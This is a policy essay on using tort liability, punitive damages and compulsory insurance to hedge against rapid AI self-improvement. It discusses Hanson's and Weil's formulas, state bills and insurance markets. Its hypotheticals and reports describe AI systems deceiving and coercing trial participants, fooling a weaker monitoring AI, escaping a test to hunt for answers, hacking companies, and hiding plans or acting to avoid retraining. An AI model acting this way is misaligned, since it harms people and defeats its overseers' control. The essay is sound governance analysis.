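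At the baseline, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, or to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the baseline risk. It rises to 29.5% if the welfare of one future generation the size of today's population is counted. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from the ranges in the table. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of runs. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026, for Stanford's business school).

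In 33% of runs, the best amount to spend was nothing. Under Jones's approximate test, spending is not worthwhile if the product of three numbers is below 1. The numbers are the share of removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the amount people would pay to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so the risk or the effectiveness of spending would have to be about a third as large for zero to be the best amount. On this approximation, the break-even risk is roughly 0.33%. Most AI researchers in the survey Jones cites gave estimates well above that, with a median of 5% or 10% depending on the question.

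Jones's figures suggest that a premium many times larger than current spending could be justified without any concern for distant generations. They are much less useful for setting a budget. Nobody has measured how well spending works, so Jones chose illustrative values for those inputs, which are the most important ones. The 8.1% figure is an average of the best choices of 10 million simulated planners who each know the true risk and the true effectiveness of spending. A government must choose one level before it knows either, so it also can't treat that average as a recommendation.

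The model also covers every way AI could cause extinction, and it assumes that spending reduces the danger at a known rate. A liability rule or a limit on research would instead reduce output and delay discoveries, and it may reduce the danger by much more or much less per dollar than the model assumes. Even a high estimate of the danger would not justify paying 5 units for a rule that companies could ignore.

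## Extra damages for accidents that come close to a catastrophe

Tort law usually lets people sue a company that injures them, which gives the company a reason to be careful. It already applies to AI developers, but it does little to deter a catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the podcaster Daniel Filan the example of a company that has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The gamble is worth about $50 billion to the company, but the expected loss to the world is $80 billion if each of eight billion lives is valued at the usual $10 million.

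Damages could go unpaid even after a disaster far short of extinction. As Weil understands it, insurance policies currently cover at most about $10 billion, enough for roughly 1,000 deaths. A larger award could bankrupt the company and leave most victims unpaid, and after a severe enough disaster there might be no court left to order payment. Weil calls these dangers uninsurable risks. His paper sets the threshold for them at $1 trillion, but he would start with a lower figure and let companies raise it by showing that they could buy more insurance.

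*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, describes a developer choosing between two ways to release a model. Both carry a 1% chance of disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. If the developer owns, say, $800 billion, its expected loss is $8 billion either way, so liability for the disaster gives it no reason to choose the safer release.

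Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme that would enlarge the pool of money for damages by making AI firms bear part of the cost of one another's catastrophes, which would also give each firm a reason to share safety tools with the rest. When a reader of Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* suggested spreading liability among several defendants, Weil replied that this would raise the largest payable award less than tenfold. He and Hanson would instead charge for the risk before a catastrophe happens, by adding to the damages for smaller accidents that resemble one.

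### Hanson's formula

Hanson would make developers strictly liable, so that they pay for harm their systems cause whether or not they were careless. The ordinary standard is negligence, under which a victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Hanson thinks proper care is hard to judge for foom. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law already imposes strict liability for blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Hanson describes such activities as unfamiliar, but courts also consider how large the danger is, how far reasonable care can reduce it and how valuable the activity is, according to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*.

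In *Foom Liability*, Hanson sets the damages with a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the total the defendant owes, and H is the harm the victims suffered. Lawmakers choose M, which must be above zero, and F, which must be above 1. N is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It was acting as an agent.
- It had a wide scope of tasks.
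- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole property that did not belong to its owner.

Each condition an accident meets multiplies the bill by F, so the bill rises steeply as accidents more closely resemble foom. M makes a close call expensive even when it did little damage. Without M, if a system caused $500 of damage while escaping its owner's control, the owner would owe only a multiple of $500.

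The rule relies on near misses being more common than catastrophes. Hanson expects this because so much has to go wrong for foom to happen. A system working on its own improvement must find an innovation that is secret, huge, useful across many tasks and able to keep producing gains. It must become an agent with broad aims, and its values must change radically. Its owners must then fail to notice, or fail to act, until it can hide its plans or resist its owners. For every case in which all of this happens, Hanson expects many in which the system fails at some step, perhaps because its owners catch it lying. Companies that worked to avoid these expensive failures would also make the worst case less likely.

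This argument assumes that near misses are fairly common. Suppose each of the eight conditions is present in half of all serious AI accidents, independently of the others. Out of 256 accidents, on average one would meet all eight conditions and 92 would meet five, six or seven. But if a system that can deceive its owners can usually also defeat them, the conditions are not independent, and near misses could be rare.

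Hanson's rule requires a victim, even though "near miss" usually means that nobody was hurt. Someone must have suffered harm that the defendant had a duty to avoid, an AI system must have been involved in causing it, and at least one of the eight conditions must have contributed. A company that catches its model trying to escape and stops it before any outsider loses anything owes no damages. Weil's rule also requires a plaintiff with a real injury. Bringing harmless incidents to light requires reporting duties, which are a different kind of rule.

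If no such accident happens, nobody pays the extra damages. When a company does pay, the money goes to someone else in society. The losses to society come from legal fees, precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, and useful systems that companies delay or withhold.

Whether those costs stay low depends on M and F. Many AI products now act as agents across a wide range of tasks, so ordinary accidents could easily meet two of the conditions. If one of these agents took $200 from a stranger's bank account, the theft would meet a third. With M at $10 million and F at 5, its developer would owe $1.25 billion, a liability few companies would accept in order to sell agents.

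Lowering M to $1,000 reduces that bill to $150,000. An accident that did $10 million of harm under the same three conditions would still cost $1.25 billion, and one that met all eight would cost at least $390 million, however little harm it did. A low M and a high F therefore come much closer to the cheap rule Hanson wants. He leaves both numbers open, hoping that people who agree on the need for caution could argue only about these values.

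### Weil's punitive damages

Punitive damages are payments beyond compensation for the victim's harm. US courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would also use them to charge developers for uninsurable risks. The total should equal the expected uninsurable harm, which is the chance of each such disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. Courts would award these damages in cases where preventing the actual injury would also have reduced the uninsurable risk.

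The formula appears in Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. N is the expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct, unlike Hanson's N, which counts conditions. CP is the plaintiff's compensation for the actual injury, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct.

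The last two symbols are elasticities. EP is the percentage by which the uninsurable risk falls when precautions reduce the plaintiff's expected injury by 1%. For example, if halving the expected injury reduces the uninsurable risk by 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms. Someone deceived by an AI system might receive a large share, because training the system not to deceive people could also make a takeover less likely, while someone injured by its faulty arithmetic would probably receive little.

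If EA is an average weighted by compensation, the plaintiffs' shares add up to one and the punitive awards add up to N. The company would then save on punitive damages by reducing the uninsurable risk, even if the small accidents continued, but not by preventing half the small accidents while leaving that risk unchanged.

To estimate N, Weil suggests testing the model for specific routes to catastrophe. For each route, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model is capable of taking it and the chance that it would take it if capable. Multiplying the two chances by the damage from that route, then adding up the results for all routes, gives a lower bound, since evaluators will have missed some routes. The estimate should be one that a reasonable person could have made at the time of training or deployment, with the information the company had or should have had. The jury should not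 raise it just because an accident later happened.

Weil is less clear about CT. He defines it as expected harm but suggests measuring the harm the system actually did. Suppose N is $2 billion and the accident had a 10% chance of happening. If CT is the actual harm, the plaintiffs receive $2 billion in total, but the company's expected payment when it decided to deploy the system was only $200 million. If CT is the harm expected at that time, it is a tenth as large, so the award rises to $20 billion and the expected payment to $2 billion. Weil's aim requires the larger award, so the jury also has to estimate how likely the accident was.

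Punitive damages can also become too large to collect. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction adds $80 billion to N. A chance of one in 80,000 adds $1 trillion, which is Weil's threshold for an uninsurable harm. Beyond that point the company cannot pay more, so it would pay the same for a dangerous system as for one a thousand times worse. It would still face bankruptcy after a near miss, which deters more than bankruptcy after extinction.

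Neither Hanson nor Weil wants victims to keep the whole award. Hanson added in 2024 that most of it should go to "a much more diffuse recipient". Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that legislatures divert part of the award to an AI safety fund.

### A clinical trial under both rules

The main example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from the staff and fools a less capable but more trusted AI that is supposed to monitor it. The drug badly harms 100 participants, who sue. The company is lucky, because the same system might have concealed its behaviour until it could do much more damage.

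Suppose 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average damage of $1 trillion. The expected uninsurable harm is 0.2% of $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Each participant receives $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages, an equal share of the $2 billion.

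Suppose that in Hanson's formula M is $10 million and F is 5. The system clearly acted as an agent and deceived people intentionally, and running a trial arguably counts as a wide scope of tasks, so N is 3. That makes D ($10 million + $10 million) × 125, or $2.5 billion. If the jury also decides that relying on a weaker AI for supervision was negligent monitoring, N is 4 and D is $12.5 billion.

| Rule | What the jury finds | Total owed |
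|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Two conditions | $500 million |
| Hanson | Three conditions | $2.5 billion |
| Hanson | Four conditions | $12.5 billion |
| Weil | 0.02% chance of catastrophe | $210 million |
| Weil | 0.2% chance of catastrophe | $2.01 billion |
| Weil | 2% chance of catastrophe | $20.01 billion |

The middle rows for each rule are close only because of the values chosen for M and F. Both rules are very sensitive to findings that reasonable jurors could disagree about.

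The two proposals also respond differently to how many people were hurt. If the same system had harmed 1,000 participants, Weil's total would rise only from $2.01 billion to $2.1 billion, because the risk of catastrophe would be the same. Hanson's would rise from $2.5 billion to $13.75 billion, because his formula multiplies the actual harm. The number of people who joined the trial is very weak evidence of how close the system came to something worse, so Weil's result makes more sense here.

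### A fixed formula or a jury's judgment

Weil told Filan that Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts it would limit discretion much, because many of the conditions are matters of degree and a court would not know how to count a system that is "sorta kinda self-improving". Weil also finds it arbitrary to give every condition the same weight. Each multiplies the damages by F, even though fighting an owner for control is surely more alarming than having a wide scope of tasks.

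Lawmakers could fix the weights by giving each condition its own multiplier, and they could use partial scores for matters of degree. Deciding who should estimate the risk is harder. Under Weil's rule, every jury must estimate the probability of catastrophe after hearing from experts who disagree about it, whereas juries don't need a probability under Hanson's rule. Lawmakers would still need some view of the danger to choose M and F sensibly, but they would debate it only once, and companies would know the result before they built anything.

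Filan suggested as a compromise that experts design a simple formula that approximates Weil's and leaves juries as little discretion as possible. Weil thought this would be very useful if someone could find quantities that juries can estimate easily, but he did not think anyone could do so yet. Judges would probably not bind juries to such a formula on their own authority, but a legislature could write one into a statute. This compromise looks like the best way forward for a hedge that people with very different estimates must accept. A published schedule in Hanson's style would approximate Weil's formula and make the damages predictable.

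### If there are no warning shots

Neither rule can charge for a danger that produces no smaller accidents first. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) calls these accidents "warning shots" and acknowledges that his rule would fail for any uninsurable risk that is unlikely to produce them.

Weil's main defence is that companies respond to what they expect to pay. If they think a near miss is likely and know what it will cost, they may take enough care that it never happens. Filan replied that ten cases would be much better than one, because some victims will not sue and individual juries are unpredictable. Weil agreed that more cases would help.

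The rarer warning shots are, the larger each award must be. In the example where N is $2 billion, the award must be $20 billion if a near miss has a 10% chance of happening and $200 billion if the chance is 1%. At 0.1% it must be $2 trillion, which nobody could pay, so the rule stops working properly well before the chance of a warning shot falls to zero.

This is a particular problem with foom. People who fear it most tend to think that a sufficiently capable system would wait to act until it was sure to succeed. If they are right, a rule based on failed attempts offers little protection against foom. Weil expects some systems to reveal themselves anyway, because they have narrow goals or a short time horizon, or because they fear that retraining will change their goals if they wait. The rule is better suited to a broader intelligence explosion, which would involve many companies and many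 successive models, with more chances for something to go wrong in public.

Recent events give some support to Hanson and Weil. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* says Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during testing. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. Misbehaviour short of catastrophe is evidently common, but lawsuits will be much less so because they need an outsider who was harmed and can trace the harm to a particular system. Systems that do AI research inside a company may have little contact with outsiders until late in the process.

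### If companies prevent or hide only the small accidents

A company facing these damages could try to avoid lawsuits rather than catastrophe. After the clinical trial, for example, it could train its system never to deceive trial participants without reducing the system's wider tendency to deceive. Weil recognises this danger and relies on the elasticities to counter it. If the cheapest way to prevent an injury would do nothing about the uninsurable risk, that injury attracts no punitive damages, so the company has no extra reason to concentrate on preventing it.

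Weil also notes that this defence fails if a company eliminates all the compensable accidents, because no plaintiff can then collect damages, however large the remaining risk. Hanson's formula has the same problem. It also doesn't include elasticities, so it depends even more on the small accidents having the same causes as the large ones.

Companies might also avoid looking for risks. Ramakrishnan warns that any form of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because their own records can become evidence against them. He considers this especially serious in AI, where the companies have most of the expertise needed to understand the risks. Strict liability only partly helps, because victims can win without proving carelessness, but such proof can still increase the award.

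Weil's rule makes this problem worse in one respect, because a test that reveals a higher chance of catastrophe also raises N. His standard of what the company "should have had" is meant to stop it from benefiting from ignorance, but a jury may struggle to decide what a test that nobody ran would have found. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose a harmful incident, or that do not hire competent independent investigators. He doubts that these changes would be enough without regulation. The extra damages would still be a sensible addition to either rule, because they make concealment more expensive than disclosure.

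### Tiny probabilities in the jury room

Juries have no experience telling a 0.2% chance of catastrophe from a 0.02% chance, yet in the clinical trial case that difference changes the damages by $1.8 billion. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. A regulator has to make the estimate before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can learn from how a particular system failed.

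He adds that individual juries can be wrong as long as their errors are not biased. This holds only if defendants can pay even the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $2 billion, but half of all juries award $1 billion and half award $3 billion. The average award is correct, but a company with only $2 billion would pay $1 billion in half the cases and $2 billion in the other half, or $1.5 billion on average. Random errors then lead to too little deterrence, and the problem gets worse as awards approach the company's total wealth. Hanson's steep multiplier has the same problem.

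### Should liability lead or fill gaps?

Weil wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI policy. Van der Merwe and colleagues would give it a smaller role. They see tort law as a way to fill the gap until proper regulation exists, and as a useful supplement afterwards. Their objections go beyond the size of the harm:

- Victims may be unable to trace an injury to a particular AI system or developer.
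- Cases can take years or even decades, and most settle before a court has clarified the law.
- The companies most eager to deploy a model may be those that most underestimate its danger, so the threat of damages affects them least.
- Developers do not capture all the benefits of their work, so making them pay for all the harm could discourage useful innovation.

Weil answers the point about delay by asking legislatures to announce the rules in advance. He would require insurance to bring in a decision-maker more cautious than an overconfident company. He thinks governments should reward wider benefits with subsidies instead of letting developers impose risks on other people. He also argues that regulators can require established safety practices but are poorly placed to make companies discover new ones, and that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI safe.

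Announcing the rule early is a weaker answer to the problem of delay if AI progress becomes very fast, because companies would still pay the damages just as late. A company that expects to transform the economy within two years may care little about a judgment due in five.

Ramakrishnan, a co-author of van der Merwe's, makes a more specific case against strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that might cause a ruinous disaster can improve its chance of escaping liability by taking more care. Under strict liability, it must pay however careful it was, so once the possible damage exceeds its assets, it gains nothing by making the disaster smaller. His example with the two releases illustrates this.

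Near-miss damages largely answer that objection. Under Weil's rule, the expected uninsurable harm is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the more profitable one. The developer can pay either amount out of $800 billion, so it again has a financial reason to choose the safer release. This works as long as a near miss is likely enough to keep the awards affordable.

A very large award also creates a danger. Ramakrishnan points out that a company facing ruin may "gamble for resurrection" by taking new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. An AI developer that owes $12.5 billion might race to build a more powerful system. Courts could reduce this risk by ordering payment quickly, but a company that cannot pay has little to lose by gambling. Because of such incentives, Ramakrishnan now considers regulation urgent, although in 2024 he thought it might be premature and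 favoured building on tort law.

Under Hanson's argument for a hedge, the rule must reduce the danger by enough to justify its cost. It could do that alongside regulation, without liability being the main policy. Weil himself supports some regulation, provided that complying with it does not shield companies from lawsuits.

### What US law allows

Strict liability is the easier part of either proposal. Weil told Filan that courts could treat training and deploying some AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity without departing radically from existing law, but he does not expect them to do so soon. Ramakrishnan thinks this classification will become harder to defend as dangerous capabilities spread, because courts consider whether an activity is uncommon.

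They also disagree about whether negligence would be enough. Weil argues that a victim cannot point to a missing precaution when no known precaution would have worked, and that courts will not treat the decision to build or release the system as careless in itself. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can, as they have with drug companies that sold a medicine too harmful for anyone to take. In every AI case he has found, the developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

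Punitive damages face much higher barriers. US courts require malice or recklessness, and the constitutional right to due process makes them reluctant to approve awards that are a large multiple of the actual harm. In the clinical trial example, Weil's proposed punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. No precedent supports basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, courts also could not make an exception for AI alone, so Weil looks mainly to legislatures. A clear statute might also ease the constitutional problem by giving companies fair warning.

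Another obstacle is that in almost every state, nobody can recover damages for what a life was worth to the person who lost it. Relatives can sue for their own losses, and the estate can sue for what the person suffered before death. Applied literally, these rules would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero. Weil doubts that a court would reach that result, but he wants states to change the law.

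State legislators have begun to propose strict liability for AI. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) would make developers liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the system. A developer could avoid liability by showing that its system met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. The system in the clinical trial would not qualify for this defense, since a human recruiter who deceived patients would clearly fall below the standard. Weil endorsed the bill in a General Assembly press release.

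A new bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), followed in February 2026. In testimony for the industry group TechNet, Gilrein (2026) objected that the bill would impose strict liability on developers "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" and make the state a national outlier. In April, FastDemocracy's *HB 8052* (2026) still listed the bill's referral to the House Judiciary Committee as the latest action.

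New York's proposed Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act would make developers strictly liable for injuries to non-users from models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill was in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50.

Other proposals would treat AI models as products, making developers liable for defects. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model state bill of this kind, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis 2026). The bill would also let a victim collect the full damages from any one of several responsible companies, which is called joint and several liability. But product liability law usually covers only what a company sells. Unless a bill extends that law, it would not cover accidents from internal use, where rapid recursive self-improvement would begin.

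The first major lawsuits over general-purpose models concern more familiar harm. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the family of a teenager who died by suicide alleges that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him and that the company rushed it to market. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan lists several similar suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies. These cases may establish how courts judge a developer's care, but they concern deaths that occurred, not a larger disaster that might have followed.

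Lawmakers also face pressure to limit liability. OpenAI has supported a state bill that would do so for catastrophic AI harm, as reported in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Weil acknowledges that when legislatures reform tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue. He hopes that lawmakers will one day be worried enough to consider bans and pauses, and that making companies pay for the risks they take will then seem moderate.

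## Compulsory liability insurance

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns, and compulsory insurance can extend that deterrence. Suppose a start-up worth $5 billion plans to release a system with a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million, but the start-up expects to lose only $50 million, so it would not spend $60 million on a precaution that removed the whole risk. If the law made it buy $20 billion of liability insurance, a fair premium would be at least $200 million, and the precaution would save the start-up more than it cost.

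Weil wants legislatures to add such a requirement to strict liability. It would work roughly like this:

1. The law sets how much cover a developer must carry, and the amount rises with the dangerous capabilities of its models.
2. The developer applies to an insurer, whose underwriters examine the system and decide whether to accept the risk.
3. The insurer quotes a premium based on how likely a claim is and how large it could be, and may insist on particular safeguards.
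4. A developer that cannot get a policy it can afford may not deploy the system, unless its investors put up enough capital to cover the damages themselves.

Premiums fall due before launch, so a company cannot disregard them as it might a court judgment years away.

Compulsory insurance only works if developers are liable for the harm they cause. An insurer pays what its customer owes, so if courts or legislatures shield developers from liability, premiums stop reflecting the danger, as Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*. Insurance can also make companies less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers limit it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting the customer's operations, and refusing claims when the customer has broken the policy's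 terms.

Weil's requirement takes effect at deployment, but rapid recursive self-improvement would begin in internal use, so a hedge against it would have to require insurance before a company used a powerful model for AI research. Internal use can harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a sealed test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test answers (Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*).

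### A more cautious judge

Suppose the true chance that a new kind of system causes a disaster is 1%, and five developers estimate it at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. Their average estimate is 1.7%, so as a group they are not too optimistic. But the developer most likely to go ahead is the one that believes 0.1%, and the threat of damages deters it only a tenth as much as it should. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, gives this "winner's curse" as a reason to make insurance compulsory, since the optimistic developer would then pay a premium based on somebody else's estimate.

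An insurer has good reason to be more careful, because it gets none of the profit if the system succeeds and the law requires it to hold reserves against large claims. Insurers also tend to charge extra when they are unsure of a risk. Weil prefers this scrutiny to audits by firms that developers choose and pay, because an insurer that is too lenient loses its own money.

However, insurers can suffer from the same curse. If five insurers offer quotes, the developer will probably buy from the one that most underestimates the danger.

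The best evidence that insurers can judge rare disasters comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. The insurers' figure was of the right order of magnitude, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but did the research before joining.

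Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransom payments. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thinks catastrophe cover can avoid these problems because insurers would have to pool their capital and so would have little reason to undercut one another. He recommends a narrow mandate under which one specialised insurer covers a few major developers, for catastrophic risks only.

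That would deal with the cheapest-quote problem, but the insurer would still need to understand systems that change quickly. Reactors of a given design behave much the same from year to year, but if AI is speeding up AI research, a policy priced on January's model could be badly out of date by June. The underwriter would therefore need continuous access to the developer's internal models, which underwriters don't have now. Allen cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that restricted access to the most capable models leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

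### What a limit on cover leaves out

In Weil's clinical-trial example, a 0.2% chance of $1 trillion in harm means an expected harm of $2 billion. If the policy pays at most $10 billion, the insurer's expected payout is 0.2% of that, or $20 million. A premium based on that payout would charge the developer for 1% of the expected harm.

| Limit of cover | Expected payout | Share of expected harm |
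|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $600,000 | 0.03% |
| $10 billion | $20 million | 1% |
| $100 billion | $200 million | 10% |
| $1 trillion | $2 billion | 100% |

Real premiums would be higher, because the insurer has to keep money available for a claim. If it sets aside $10 billion and needs an extra 5% annual return on that money, the premium rises by $500 million a year, 25 times the expected payout. The added charge would discourage developers from building risky systems at all, but it would do little to make them build safer ones, since it hardly changes when the risk falls.

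A $10 billion policy also adds little to what victims could collect from a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, at least if the company keeps its value after the disaster. The policy would be useful mainly because the insurer would make an independent assessment of the risk. Near-miss damages could make up some of the missing 99%. A $10 billion policy is large enough to cover the $2 billion award in the clinical-trial case, so an insurer that covered such awards would have to consider the larger danger too.

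### What insurers offered in 2026

The $10 billion figure is Weil's estimate of the largest liability policies in general, and AI developers can buy far less. Allen reports that specialist AI insurers offer at most $25–50 million per customer, and that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to about $300 million, though Semafor notes that the figure is disputed. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. When the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). It added that its current policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

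Many ordinary business insurance policies used to cover AI losses simply because they did not exclude them, which is known as "silent AI" coverage. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this is ending. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard US policy forms introduced an optional exclusion for injury and damage from generative AI. More than 60 insurers have filed to exclude AI, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to Allen. By August, there were 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force, and no state-licensed insurer sold a product to replace the lost cover (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*).

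Not all insurers exclude AI yet. In September, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, which leaves customers to argue over each claim (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Some British insurers have begun to add explicit AI cover to their policies (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*).

Insurers normally rely on losses being small and independent, so that premiums from many customers cover the few who have accidents. AI losses are not independent, because thousands of businesses use the same few models and one defect could hurt all of them at once. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged generative AI against nine standard tests of insurability and found that it failed three, including the test for the largest possible loss. Claims also vary too widely to give insurers a useful average, from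 the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada paid over a chatbot's false answer to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

These reasons concern copyright, faulty answers and hacking, so an insurer's refusal in 2026 is weak evidence about the danger of rapid recursive self-improvement. Under a mandate covering every kind of AI harm, copyright lawsuits could stop a developer from deploying a model, which is one argument for Trout's narrower mandate.

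The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insurability are exaggerated. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber risk. They may well be right, but Allen notes that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. That is much too slow to hedge against something many forecasters expect within a few years.

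### McCluskey's five scenarios

The blogger Peter McCluskey has made the most explicit forecast of what compulsory insurance against foom would do. He at first thought Hanson's liability proposal amounted to a near-total ban on advanced AI, but later supported it as a modest improvement over any pause or ban that seemed likely. He would require the most ambitious developers worldwide to carry $10 billion to $100 billion of cover.

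He argues mainly that whoever has to pay for an accident has better reasons to study the risk than politicians, officials or industry standards committees. He also thinks such a rule is less likely to protect established companies or permanently hold back good technology.

McCluskey guesses that liability would provide about a tenth of the ideal incentive, because the worst accidents would cost more than anyone could pay. $100 billion of cover happens to provide the same fraction in the clinical-trial example. The shortfall doesn't trouble him much, because a company that believed its system had a 5% chance of killing everyone would probably not need a financial reason to stop. He worries more about an overconfident company whose insurer sees a 5% chance of a minor war where he sees a 5% chance of extinction. The insurer's concern about even that lesser disaster might be enough to change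 the company's plans.

He then assumes that governments have agreed internationally to impose strict liability for foom-like accidents, and gives his probabilities for what would follow:

| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 5% | Insurers are reluctant to cover key research, expected court awards keep rising, and nobody finds a way around the rule |
| Leaky ban | 55% | Developers postpone large training runs, which gains one to five years, but clever start-ups build risky systems that fall outside the rule |
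| Intended result | 10% | Development slows by a year or two and companies do more safety research |
| Oligopoly | 10% | A handful of companies buy policies for perhaps $10 billion each and smaller ones drop out |
| No effect | 20% | Companies press on whatever the insurance costs, especially if they may insure themselves |

McCluskey calls these guesses vague intuitions, but he puts the combined probability of the two kinds of ban at 60%. He can accept a ban because he thinks the danger is grave, although he is unsure whether an imperfectly enforced one would make the world safer, since more reckless developers might take the lead. Someone who doubts that rapid self-improvement will happen would see a ban as the loss of several years of useful research. For that person, McCluskey's most likely outcome fails Hanson's requirement that the rule do little harm if the risk is low.

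He expects an oligopoly to make people slightly safer by stopping a few reckless companies and easing the race between the rest, but also to concentrate power. He also considered that China might treat the restrictions as an attempt to shut it out of AI, and counted this scenario as part of the leaky ban. Overall, he guesses that compulsory insurance has a 5% chance of producing an important safety benefit, which he thinks would be very valuable given how precarious the situation is.

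Even in his hoped-for scenario, the market takes 18 months to form. Insurers first want more than $10 billion to cover the most reputable developers. A year later one insurer sells a policy for $5 billion, and six months after that several policies are available for $3 billion each. If those policies provide $100 billion of cover, the top of his range, the premium is 3% of the limit, or 15 times the 0.2% risk in the clinical-trial example. The 18-month wait is also slightly longer than the 17 months that software progress takes to reach ten times today's pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Lawmakers would therefore have to introduce the requirement well before the danger was obvious.

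### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover commercial reactors at a price electricity companies could afford. The US Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires operators to buy insurance and limits their liability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers of coverage: ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backstops the rest. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory AI insurance on this model.

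The industry layer gives each company a reason to watch the others. Nuclear operators that belong to a jointly owned insurer must also join an institute that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute raised them with the company's board and the nuclear regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

Allen doubts that the scheme would transfer easily. There are about a hundred US reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, while businesses use AI models in millions of different ways. This objection is strong for ordinary AI losses but weaker for rapid self-improvement, which would probably begin at one of a few companies with very large data centres. Having so few companies creates another difficulty, because each would owe much more. Splitting $13 billion among five AI developers comes to $2.6 billion each, compared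 with $130 million per reactor when it is split among a hundred.

Weil objects that Price-Anderson makes the public carry the risk of the largest disasters. He thinks this makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so they can rely on rules to prevent accidents, but nobody can yet write rules to make a highly capable AI system safe. Weil therefore wants developers to bear the cost of the worst cases, directly or through insurers. Under the nuclear limits, the industry would pay at most $13.5 billion toward a $1 trillion disaster. If that disaster had a 0.2% chance of happening, the expected harm would be $2 billion, and the industry's expected payment would be at most $27 million.

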